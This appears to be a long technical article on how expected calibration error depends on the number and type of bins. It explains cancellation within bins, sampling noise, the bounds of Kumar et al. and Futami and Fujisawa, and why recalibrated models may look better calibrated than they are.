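# Expected calibration error with few bins and large test sets: does it overstate the reliability of safety-critical models?

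## What does expected calibration error measure, and what is the concern about few bins?

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from how often the model is right. Researchers report it for image classifiers, credit-scoring systems, diagnostic tools and language models, and a lower figure is better. They usually compute it by sorting predictions into 10 to 20 groups, called bins, and comparing the average predicted probability with the success rate in each bin. If some predictions in a bin are overconfident and others underconfident, the errors offset each other in the averages, and the model can look better calibrated than it is.

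### Calibration and its true error

Suppose a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If it rains on about 70 of those days, the forecasts at that level are calibrated, because the stated probability matches the observed frequency. If it rains on only 50, the service was overconfident about rain. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains that a fully calibrated model shows this match at every level of confidence, so its 90% predictions come true nine times in ten and its 60% predictions six times in ten.

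Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection where half the pictures show dogs and half show cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dog from a cat.

A classifier with more than two possible answers assigns a probability to each and predicts the most probable one. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a skin lesion an 80% probability of being a benign mole, 15% of being melanoma and 5% of being anything else. It predicts a benign mole with a top-label confidence of 0.80, which is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. Most published ECE figures cover only this probability. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) object that these figures leave out the second and third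 most likely diagnoses, which a physician may care about a good deal.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two cases where a network's confidence matters in practice: a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnosis network that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both depend on confidence being low when the network is likely to be wrong.

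Three definitions make the idea exact. The calibration curve, written *c*(*p*), is the model's true accuracy among all predictions it makes with confidence *p*. The calibration gap at *p* is *c*(*p*) − *p*; a model that is right 82% of the time when it states 90% has a gap of −0.08 there, and a negative gap means overconfidence. The true calibration error is the average size of that gap over the whole population of cases, with no binning. Writing *P* for the confidence of a randomly drawn prediction, it comes in two common versions:

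$$\text{L1 error} = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert c(P) - P \rvert \qquad\qquad \text{L2 error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(c(P) - P\bigr)^2}$$

The L1 error weights all gaps in proportion to their size, while the L2 error gives large gaps extra weight. Some papers, including *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022), leave off the square root in the L2 error, so the same error can appear as 0.05 in one paper and 0.0025 in another.

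Nobody can observe the true calibration error directly. A network can output any value between 0 and 1, and a test set will rarely contain two predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8713, let alone the hundreds needed to estimate accuracy at that value. Kumar and colleagues say that estimating the true calibration error is impossible without assuming that the calibration curve is smooth, which no one can verify in practice.

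Researchers use the name ECE for both the true calibration error and its usual estimate, which causes some confusion. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE as the true L1 error. Guo and colleagues use the name for the estimate, and Kängsepp and colleagues read the E as "estimated" to distinguish the two. "Binned ECE" is a less ambiguous name for the estimate.

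### Binned ECE by hand

Binning gets round the shortage of identical confidences by pooling predictions whose confidences are close. With *n* predictions sorted into *M* bins, of which bin *m* holds *n*<sub>m</sub>, the formula is

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m \bigr\rvert$$

Take ten predictions by the imaginary skin-lesion model and five bins, each 0.2 wide. The two lowest bins are empty. The others work out like this:

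| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 (wrong), 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 | 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 (wrong), 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.068 |

The last column adds up to 0.090, so the model's confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. Most of that comes from the top bin, where confidence is 92% and accuracy is 75%. The L2 version, the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps, is 0.111.

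If all ten predictions go into one bin, their mean confidence is 0.766 and seven of the ten are right, so binned ECE falls to 0.066 even though the model has not changed. The middle group was slightly underconfident, so its 0.012 is now subtracted from the overconfidence in the other groups instead of added to it. This loss of measured error is called cancellation. Simple algebra shows that merging bins can lower binned ECE or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

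Ten predictions are far too few for a real measurement. If the prediction at 0.95 had been right, the three-bin ECE would have dropped from 0.090 to 0.054. This chance variation, called sampling noise, makes binned ECE come out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The table uses equal-width bins, which cover equal ranges of confidence. Equal-mass bins instead hold equal numbers of predictions. Two equal-mass bins would separate the five lowest confidences from the five highest, with gaps of −0.04 and −0.092. Binned ECE would then be 0.066, the same as with a single bin, because both halves are overconfident on average and their gaps don't cancel when combined.

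The choice matters more for real networks than for this toy example, because their confidences tend to cluster near 1. Nixon and colleagues observe that, with the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins, typically only one or two bins contribute most of the result. With 15 bins, the top one runs from about 0.933 to 1, so it puts predictions with a stated 6% chance of error together with those at 0.1%. On a two-class problem, top-label confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so seven of the 15 bins are always empty. The measure therefore divides most of the data less finely than the number of bins suggests.

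Researchers often report binned ECE before and after recalibration, which uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter logistic curve to the model's raw scores. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one fitted number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

### Where ten and fifteen bins came from

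The measure goes back to 2015, when Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht used it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* to evaluate a new recalibration method for two-class problems. They sorted predictions into 10 bins, and their simulated test set had 1,000 cases, or 100 per bin on average. The recalibration method itself averages over many binnings, and the range of bin counts grows with the cube root of the sample size, running from 1 to 100 bins for 1,000 cases. The theory behind that rule concerns histogram classifiers, not the measurement of calibration, but it is a little odd that the paper ties the method's bin counts to the amount of data and fixes the measure's at 10.

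According to Nixon and colleagues, the 2015 definition did not specify how to place the bins or how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues chose equal-width bins and top-label confidence, and most later work did the same. They used 15 bins for every dataset, though their test sets ranged from 1,821 film reviews to 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The average bin therefore held about 120 predictions for the film reviews and over 1,700 for the house numbers. When recalibration did not improve calibration on one set of news articles, they mentioned the binning scheme as a possible reason.

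Kängsepp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "usually 10, 15, or 20 bins are used", but noted that researchers had reached no consensus on the number of bins or their placement. Software defaults have since made the habit easy to keep. TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation functions for the widely used neural network framework PyTorch, lists 15 equal-width bins and the L1 norm as defaults on the *Calibration Error* page of its version 1.0.0 documentation. Users can change either setting, but those who don't get the 2017 convention, whatever the size of their test set.

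Papers from 2026 show the convention still at work:

- Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, fixes 10 equal-width bins for nine credit-risk datasets. With a fifth of each dataset held out for testing, the test sets run from 200 cases to about 50,300, which means an average of 20 cases per bin at one end and about 5,000 at the other. Cavus acknowledges that ECE may mask differences within bins, and reports it next to a measure of how often equally good models disagree about the same applicant.
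- *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) prints the code of its ECE function, which uses 15 equal-width bins unless the caller asks for something else. The researchers checked the function against the TorchMetrics version and got the same results apart from minor numerical differences.
- *Beyond ECE* (2026), which proposes alternatives to the measure, describes the classical definition as one with equal-width bins, "usually 15".

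*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists dependence on the number of bins among the limitations of expected calibration error, but still reports the measure because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it as a standard baseline.

Other recent work departs from the convention. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, calculates ECE with 50 bins and repeats the calculation with 20, 30 and 40; the results for most methods changed little. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) bases the number of bins on the data, adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. In medicine, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* keeps 15 bins but makes them equal-mass,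 and adds measures that don't use bins.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ten equal-width bins as a common implementation but uses equal-mass bins instead. It sets the number of bins with the Sturges rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, adds one and rounds up. This gives 11 bins for the paper's 1,000 test items and would give only 21 for a million, so the number of bins can stay close to the customary range even when it depends on the size of the test set.

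These examples show that researchers still use 10 and 15 bins, sometimes on test sets with tens of thousands of cases, but not how common this is. The statements about what researchers "usually" do are some evidence, because they come from people who know the field, but they are not surveys of published papers.

### The concern as a chain of claims

The worry is that this convention leads people to trust models in dangerous settings more than they should. That conclusion rests on four separate claims:

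1. Evaluators use few bins on large test sets.
2. With few bins, binned ECE comes out below the true calibration error.
3. Developers, buyers or regulators read the low figure as evidence that the model's confidence is reliable.
4. On the strength of that reading, someone uses the model in a way that is unsafe.

Data or mathematics can test the statistical claims about bin counts and understated error. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier papers reported errors lower than the true ones, and Nixon and colleagues warn that cancellation can bring the measured error of a miscalibrated model close to zero. Sampling noise can push the measured error up while cancellation pulls it down. The claim should therefore include the size of the test set, because more data reduces the noise but doesn't separate two predictions that share a bin. If a model is underconfident at 0.94 and overconfident at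 0.99, those errors will offset each other in a 15-bin calculation whether the test set has a thousand cases or a million.

A theorem about bins can't settle how people interpret ECE or what they do as a result. Researchers certainly treat it as evidence. Nixon and colleagues call it the default choice in industry and research and list papers that use it to validate calibration. Guo and colleagues judged temperature scaling "surprisingly effective" largely from 15-bin results, such as a fall from 16.53% to 1.26% for one image classifier. To find out whether a hospital or a car maker has relied on such a number, we would need evidence about procurement, approval and daily use. In the hand-over arrangement that Guo and colleagues describe, an overconfident diagnosis network would keep cases that should go to a doctor. But a hospital might set its hand-over threshold from a separate clinical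 trial and never look at the ECE, and then an understated ECE would do no harm there.

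## How can wide bins hide miscalibration even with unlimited data?

Suppose a model gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.94 and the other half 0.98, and is right 96% of the time in both groups. It is underconfident by two percentage points in the first group and overconfident by two in the second. Because the gaps are the same size, the L1 and L2 errors are both 0.02.

With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin holds every prediction. Mean confidence in that bin is 0.96 and so is accuracy, and binned ECE is therefore 0. Bins 0.02 wide would separate the two groups and recover the full error. More test cases would not, as these averages over many random test sets show:

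| Test predictions | Binned ECE, 15 bins | Binned ECE, bins 0.02 wide | True L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The 0.005 in the first row is sampling noise. As the test set grows, the 15-bin result converges to 0, even though the true calibration error is greater than 0.

A formula in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects for the squared version of the measure. Let *w*<sub>m</sub> be the share of the population that falls in bin *m*, *g*<sub>m</sub> the average calibration gap there, and σ<sub>m</sub>² the variance of the difference between outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and confidence. With *n* test cases, the expected result is

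$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{squared binned error}] = \sum_m w_m\, g_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \sigma_m^2\,\bigl(1-(1-w_m)^n\bigr)$$

The second sum is the noise, which shrinks as *n* grows, while the first sum doesn't contain *n*. In the example, the average gap in the only occupied bin is zero, so the formula reduces to about 0.039/*n*, while the true squared error stays at 0.0004.

The original justification for the measure is therefore incomplete. In their supplement, Guo and colleagues argue that binned ECE approximates the true error because, for large *n*, a bin's measured gap is close to the gap at a single confidence inside it. But more data only bring the bin's measured accuracy closer to the average accuracy across the bin. For the argument to hold, the bin must also be narrow enough that the gap hardly changes across it.

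### Why binned error cannot exceed the true error

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning either lowers the calibration error or leaves it unchanged. The calibration gap is *g*(*P*) = *c*(*P*) − *P*. With unlimited data, a bin's accuracy equals the average of *c*(*P*) over the bin, and its mean confidence equals the average of *P*. Accuracy minus mean confidence is therefore the average of *g*(*P*), in which positive and negative gaps can cancel.

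For the L1 error, the rest follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the size of an average is never larger than the average of the sizes. The average of +0.02 and −0.02 is 0, but the average of their sizes is 0.02. Applying this in every bin and adding up the bins gives

$$\sum_m w_m \,\bigl\lvert \mathbb{E}[\,g(P) \mid \text{bin } m\,] \bigr\rvert \;\le\; \sum_m w_m\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lvert g(P)\rvert \mid \text{bin } m\,\bigr] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\lvert g(P)\rvert$$

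The left side is the population value of binned ECE, and the right side is the true L1 error.

The L2 error needs Jensen's inequality, which covers any function whose graph curves upward. For squaring, it says that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The difference between the two is the variance, so in this case we know exactly how much error goes missing:

$$\text{true L2}^2 = \text{binned L2}^2 + \sum_m w_m \,\text{Var}\bigl(g(P) \mid \text{bin } m\bigr)$$

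Kumar and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality to all calibration errors that raise the gap to a power of 1 or more, including L1 and L2.

Splitting bins never lowers the binned error if every new bin lies inside an old one, as when going from 10 equal-width bins to 20. Going from 10 to 15 can lower it, because some new bins straddle old edges. For example, a model might state 0.89 confidence half the time and 0.91 the other half, and be right 90% of the time in both groups. With 10 bins, an edge at 0.9 separates the groups, and the measured error is the full 0.01. With 15, both groups fall in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933, and the measured error is 0. So if the error rises and falls across 10, 15 and 20 bins, the cause isn't necessarily noise.

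### How much can bins hide?

In the worst case, binning can completely hide a large calibration error. Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins, and any model whose output varies continuously from 0 to 1 without repeating a value, there is some population of cases on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

Suppose a model's forecast chances of rain are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and it rains on every day with a forecast below 0.50 and on no day with a forecast above it. With 15 equal-width bins, all the forecasts fall in the middle bin, and their mean is 0.50. It rains on half the days, which matches the mean forecast, so the binned error is 0. But the true probability of rain on each day is 0 or 1, so every forecast is off by at least 0.49. If an evaluator uses narrower bins, the same pattern can repeat inside each one.

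This example is very contrived. Someone has to choose the weather after seeing both the model and the bins, all the forecasts have to sit within two percentage points of each other, and rain has to go from certain to impossible between a forecast of 0.499 and one of 0.501. No one should expect a trained network to behave like that. But the example does show that no number of bins guarantees anything about the true error unless we assume something about the shape of the calibration curve.

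Milder examples are less contrived. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, a model predicts probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often for events whose true probability is 1/2. Its true error is 1/4, but its binned error with a single bin is 0. A real model could plausibly fail this way, by predicting differences that don't exist, though nobody evaluates models with one bin. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives an example with three bins where the binned error is also 0. The paper's own measure, the largest total error over any range of confidence, is at least 0.2 for that example.

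The extreme cases cannot occur under the modest assumption that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises, and never rises more than twice as fast as confidence. The calibration gap then changes by at most one point per point of confidence, or 0.067 across a bin 1/15 wide. Cancellation can remove at most half of that change, 0.033, and does so when half the predictions sit at each end of the bin. The limit is 0.05 with 10 bins and 0.01 with bins 0.02 wide. In the opening example, the two confidences are 0.04 apart and cancellation removes 0.02, the most this assumption allows.

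A ceiling of 0.033 is far below 0.49, but it isn't negligible next to the errors that researchers report for recalibrated models. Guo and colleagues reduced an image classifier's measured calibration error to 1.26%. Under this assumption, and leaving sampling noise aside, its true error could be as high as about 4.6%. It would reach that limit only if the predictions in every bin were unluckily arranged. The assumption itself also can't be verified from data.

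If the curve is not smooth, the losses can be much larger. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) studies models that forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, by assigning probabilities to its possible values. Each outcome falls at some percentile of its forecast, and for a calibrated model these percentiles are spread evenly. Calibration error here measures how uneven the spread is, and Kipnis uses the triangle inequality to show that binning can reduce this error but never increase it.

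In Kipnis's example, the unevenness is a wave with 50 cycles, and the true error is 0.127. Ten equal-width bins each hold exactly five cycles, so the binned error is 0. By Kipnis's formula, 15 bins would give a binned error of only about 0.01, and 303 bins about 0.12. The example is not evidence about whether real classifiers' calibration curves have such fine ripples, which is an empirical question.

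### When bins hide nothing

For the L1 error, the proof also shows that binning is harmless when each bin contains only overconfidence or only underconfidence. The true error in a bin is the sum of its overconfident and underconfident parts, a decomposition that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove for two-class models in *V-ECE*. Binned ECE measures only the difference between the two parts, so it underestimates the true error by twice the smaller part. In the opening example, each part is 0.01, so the underestimate is 0.02.

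If the gap between confidence and accuracy keeps the same sign throughout a bin, nothing cancels and binning doesn't reduce the L1 error, however wide the bin is and however much the gap varies inside it. With unlimited data, even a single bin gives the correct L1 error for a model that is overconfident at every level, because the error is mean confidence minus accuracy. Such a model is an obvious danger in safety-critical use, and the usual 10 or 15 bins measure its error correctly.

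For two-class models, the measured error can depend on which probability the evaluator bins. A screening model might state a 90% chance of disease when the true chance is 80%, and a 10% chance when the true chance is 20%. It is overconfident both times. If the evaluator bins the probability of disease, the gaps are −0.1 and +0.1, and a single bin would cancel them. With top-label confidence, both predictions state 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, so both gaps are −0.1 and don't cancel. Binning by top-label confidence would also reveal the miscalibration of the coin-flip model above, with a measured error of 1/4.

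The L2 error is harder to preserve than the L1 error because binning lowers it whenever the gap between accuracy and confidence varies within a bin, even if the gap never changes sign. For example, if two equally large groups of predictions have confidences of 0.95 and 0.99, and both are right 94% of the time, the gaps are −0.01 and −0.05. Putting both groups in one bin gives the correct L1 error of 0.03, but it also gives an L2 error of 0.03, when the true value is 0.036. Berta and colleagues find a similar contrast for an estimator that doesn't use a fixed set of bins. Recovering the full L1 error only requires determining whether the true accuracy lies above or below each stated confidence, while recovering the squared error requires the accuracy itself.

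Binning does not reduce either error if each distinct output has its own bin, because different confidences are then never averaged together. This is easy to arrange for a forecaster who only gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. It is also easy for a model after histogram binning, a recalibration method that sorts predictions into groups and replaces each one with its group's success rate on held-out data. Kumar and colleagues argue for models with a limited set of outputs partly because the calibration error of such models can be measured. Platt scaling and temperature scaling leave a continuous range of outputs, so no finite number of bins can give each value its own.

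*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) provides an example of the same-sign condition. The study tested Laya Typed-Decisions, a small language model that chooses among fixed answers to questions about workplace cases, such as whether to pay an invoice or contain a security alert. On 2,000 decisions, the model's mean confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy, measured as agreement with reference answers from another language model, was 0.767. The model was underconfident in every occupied bin, by between 0.065 and 0.275.

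Nandakishore calculated binned ECE with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and with equal-mass bins. All four gave 0.21423, which is also the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. The decisions had 1,767 distinct confidence values, so most bins pooled many different outputs, but the choice of bins made no difference because the gap between accuracy and confidence had the same sign in every bin.

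This agreement doesn't prove that 0.214 is the true error, because all the schemes would also agree if bins that are underconfident on average contained small pockets of overconfidence. With gaps this large, though, such pockets would require abrupt reversals over short ranges of confidence, and nothing in the results suggests them. A more practical problem is that ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a value of 0.214 could describe an underconfident model or an overconfident one. According to Nandakishore, the model's documentation reads as a warning about overconfidence, when the model was actually underconfident.

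### Why recalibrated models are more exposed

Many of the low ECE figures in the literature come from recalibrated models, and there is reason to think that cancellation is more likely in these models. Recalibration removes most of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If the average gap is zero and the model still isn't perfectly calibrated, it must be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. It is less certain that some of these opposite errors fall in the same bin, but this is more likely when most predictions are in the top one or two bins, because few bin edges then separate them.

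Whether recalibration really does remove the average gap depends on how the method fits its parameters. In Platt scaling, the new confidence *q* is the logistic function of *az* + *b*, where *z* is the raw score. Guo and colleagues describe choosing *a* and *b* to minimize the log loss on held-out data, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. At the minimum, small changes to *b* or *a* no longer reduce the loss, which gives one equation for each:

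$$\sum_i (y_i - q_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \sum_i z_i\,(y_i - q_i) = 0$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first equation means that mean confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data, so Platt scaling removes the average gap there.

The second equation also requires any remaining gap to change sign at least twice, if the held-out set is large enough for noise to be unimportant. Suppose the gap changed sign only once, with the model underconfident at low scores and overconfident at high ones. The second sum would then give more weight to the errors at high scores, and the two equations could not both hold. The model might instead be underconfident at both ends of the range and overconfident in the middle. Some scaling methods minimize the mean squared error instead of the log loss, as Kumar and colleagues mention. With the same logistic curve,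 a weighted average of the gaps is then zero, and because the weights are all positive, the gaps still have to include both signs.

Temperature scaling fits the inference less well. It has only one parameter, and Guo and colleagues show that the fitted value balances raw scores instead of confidence and accuracy: the average score of the correct class has to equal the average score that the model's own probabilities predict. With two classes, this works out to

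$$\sum_i d_i\,(y_i - q_i) = 0$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the higher and the lower raw score. Since *d*<sub>i</sub> is positive, any remaining gaps must again include both signs, although the plain average of the gaps may not be zero. With three or more classes, the scores of all the classes enter the balance, and nothing prevents top-label confidence from being slightly too high everywhere. Most of the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues recalibrated have between ten and a thousand classes, so for them the inference describes a tendency and not a necessity.

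These equations hold on the data used for fitting and should hold approximately on new cases from the same source. If conditions change after deployment and the model becomes overconfident at every confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy will have a single sign again, and repeating the measurement on the new cases will give the correct gap even with wide bins.

In the Laya study, Nandakishore fitted one temperature on 1,000 decisions and measured the result on the other 1,000. ECE with 15 bins fell from 0.204 to 0.037, and the average gap went from strong underconfidence to mild overconfidence, at −0.028. A single bin would have given an ECE of only 0.028 after the fit. The 15-bin value is 0.009 higher because some bins were underconfident, although most of the error was overconfidence, and a single bin lets these opposite errors partly cancel.

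This agrees with the inference but does not support it strongly. With 1,000 decisions, sampling noise alone could flip the sign of the gap in a few bins. Most of the gap that remained after temperature scaling was also in one direction, which is possible because the method has only one parameter. And gaps of opposite sign in different bins are visible in the binned results, so they can only hint at what happens within a bin. Better evidence would come from testing a recalibrated model on a test set large enough for much finer bins. Kumar and colleagues did this and found that the measured error of a Platt-scaled image classifier rose with the number of bins.

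Recalibration can still be worthwhile. Laya's measured error fell by about four-fifths after recalibration with one fitted number, and even if the true error were at the 0.033 ceiling for a smooth curve, it would be roughly a third of its earlier value. But binned ECE will exaggerate the improvement if it measures nearly all of the error before recalibration and only part of it afterwards.

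## When does binned ECE understate the error, and when does it overstate it?

With unlimited data, binned ECE either matches the true calibration error or understates it. Sampling noise in a finite test set pushes the estimate up, so a model can look better or worse calibrated than it is, depending on the number of test cases, the number of bins and the size of the true gaps between confidence and accuracy.

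### Why sampling noise raises the measured error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.90, all in one bin. On average 90 will be right, but in a particular test set the number might be 87 or 93. Binned ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so it counts both results as an error of 0.03. Chance gaps in opposite directions therefore don't cancel over many bins or test sets, and the model gets a positive score on average although its true calibration error is zero.

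The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a bin holds *n*<sub>k</sub> predictions that are each right with probability *p*, its accuracy varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*<sub>k</sub>). This variation is roughly normal unless the bin is very small, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The expected size of the gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore

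$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_k - p \rvert \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_k}}$$

With 15 equal-mass bins and *p* close to 0.9 throughout, 1,000 test cases put about 67 predictions in each bin, and a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.029, all of it sampling noise. With a million cases, each bin holds about 66,700 predictions and the ECE is about 0.001. Halving the noise takes four times as many cases, and going from 15 bins to 100 makes it about 2.6 times larger.

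Noise distorts large gaps much less than small ones. In a bin of 67 predictions, a true gap of 0.01 has an expected measured size of 0.030, three times its true size. For true gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, the expected measured sizes are 0.053 and 0.100. Chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap, so the upward and downward variations around it largely cancel. Noise therefore distorts the measured error most for models that are already well calibrated.

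For the squared version of the measure, noise adds about the same amount whether the true gap is large or small. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* considers a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With *K* equal-width bins and *n* cases, where *n* is much larger than *K*, the expected squared error is about *K*/(6*n*). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases this is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. The paper also proves that, for any model and any bins chosen in advance, noise changes the expected squared error by at most *K*/*n*.

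Language-model evaluations sometimes use test sets so small that noise dominates the ECE. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, drew random subsets of 50 to 500 items from a dataset of 771 and calculated ECE on each. The results varied far more at the small sizes, where any bias measure derived from ECE also becomes unreliable, according to the paper. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy and ten equal-mass bins would have an ECE of more than 0.10 on 50 items and about 0.034 on 500. The experiment probably understates how much ECE varies at the larger sizes, because two random subsets of 500 from the same 771 items share about 324 of them.

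No estimator of the L1 error removes this bias completely. Berta and colleagues show this with a model that always states a probability of 0.5 for an event whose true probability is θ. The true L1 error is the distance between θ and 0.5, and its graph has a corner at θ = 0.5. The expected value of any estimate calculated from *n* outcomes is a polynomial in θ, and polynomials have no corners, so every estimator must be too high or too low on average for some values of θ.

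### Binning bias and statistical bias

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) analyses both distortions together. The binning bias is the difference between the true L1 error and the value binned ECE would have with unlimited data, and it comes from cancellation. The statistical bias is the difference between that unlimited-data value and the value measured on a test set, and it comes from the finite sample.

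With unlimited data, binned ECE is never above the true error, because errors within a bin can cancel. It is also never above the average value measured on a finite test set, because noise raises the measurement. These two facts don't determine whether the average measured value is above or below the true error. Futami and Fujisawa conclude that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average.

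They then limit the size of each bias. For *B* equal-width bins and *n* test cases, the expected distance between binned ECE and the true error is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{1+L}{B}}_{\text{binning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2B\log 2}{n}}}_{\text{statistical}}$$

The constant *L* limits the steepness of the calibration curve, so accuracy may change by at most *L* points for each point of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's curve has a slope of exactly 1.

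The binning term comes from the width of the bins. Inside a bin of width 1/*B*, a prediction's confidence differs from the bin's mean by at most 1/*B*, and its accuracy differs from the bin's accuracy by at most *L*/*B*. Adding these bounds gives (1 + *L*)/*B*.

The statistical term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result that here limits how far chance can move the sum of the signed gaps. Each test case falls in only one bin, so replacing one case can change that sum by at most 2/*n*. Since each bin can err upward or downward, the proof has to cover 2<sup>B</sup> combinations of signs, and the logarithm of that number is the *B* log 2 in the formula. A simpler argument that treats each bin separately gives a bound of *B*/√*n*, which is 0.15 with 15 bins and 10,000 cases, compared with 0.046 from Futami and Fujisawa's formula.

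With *L* = 1, the two terms are as follows:

| Test cases | Binning term, 15 bins | Statistical term, 15 bins | Binning term, 100 bins | Statistical term, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.118 |
| 100,000 | 0.133 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.133 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

At 1,000 cases, 15 bins give a lower total than 100 bins (0.28 against 0.39). By 10,000 cases, 100 bins give the lower total. At a million cases, the total is 0.032 for 100 bins but still 0.138 for 15 bins, almost all of it from binning. More data therefore help very little if the evaluator keeps 15 bins, at least under this guarantee.

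The corresponding bound for equal-mass bins is looser, at 0.66 for 15 bins and 1,000 cases, because the proof has to allow for bin edges that depend on the data. But on the benchmark that Berta and colleagues built from real classifiers, equal-mass bins came closer to the true L1 error than equal-width bins.

Futami and Fujisawa prove the guarantee only for the L1 error in two-class problems, and they say it is unclear how to extend the method to more classes. The argument for equal-width bins uses only the fact that each outcome is 0 or 1, so it should also work for top-label confidence, where a prediction is either right or wrong. A more serious restriction is that nobody knows *L* for a real model.

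The theorem also assumes that confidences vary continuously, which is often untrue of language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. With 20 equal-width bins, a confidence of 0.95 lies exactly on an edge, so the software's rule for edges determines whether answers at 0.95 share a bin with those at 1.00. With so few distinct values, an evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin.

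### The cube-root rule

More bins reduce the binning term but increase the statistical term, so some number of bins minimizes their sum. Futami and Fujisawa find that this number grows with the cube root of the test set. People often use *n*<sup>1/3</sup> itself as the rule, but this leaves out the constant in front. Minimizing the bound exactly with *L* = 1 gives about 2.3 times as many bins:

| Test cases | Bins by *n*<sup>1/3</sup> | Bins that minimize the bound, *L* = 1 | Bound at that minimum |
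|---|---|---|---|
| 3,375 | 15 | 34 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 49 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 37 | 83 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 226 | 0.03 |

Under the plain cube-root rule, the customary 15 bins suit a test set of about 3,400 cases. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins on test sets for which the rule gives between 12 and 30, and Cavus used ten on test sets for which it gives between 6 and 37. By this rule, both fixed numbers are slightly too high for the smallest test sets and much too low for the largest.

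But the rule minimizes a worst-case bound, which can be much larger than the actual bias. For predictions made with 90% confidence, the statistical term is about five times the noise that a perfectly calibrated model would show. The binning term can be even looser, because it allows for a loss in every bin. If the calibration gap changes sign only once, only one bin can contain both overconfidence and underconfidence. With 15 bins, predictions spread evenly across them and *L* = 1, cancellation then removes at most 0.0044, while the binning term is 0.133.

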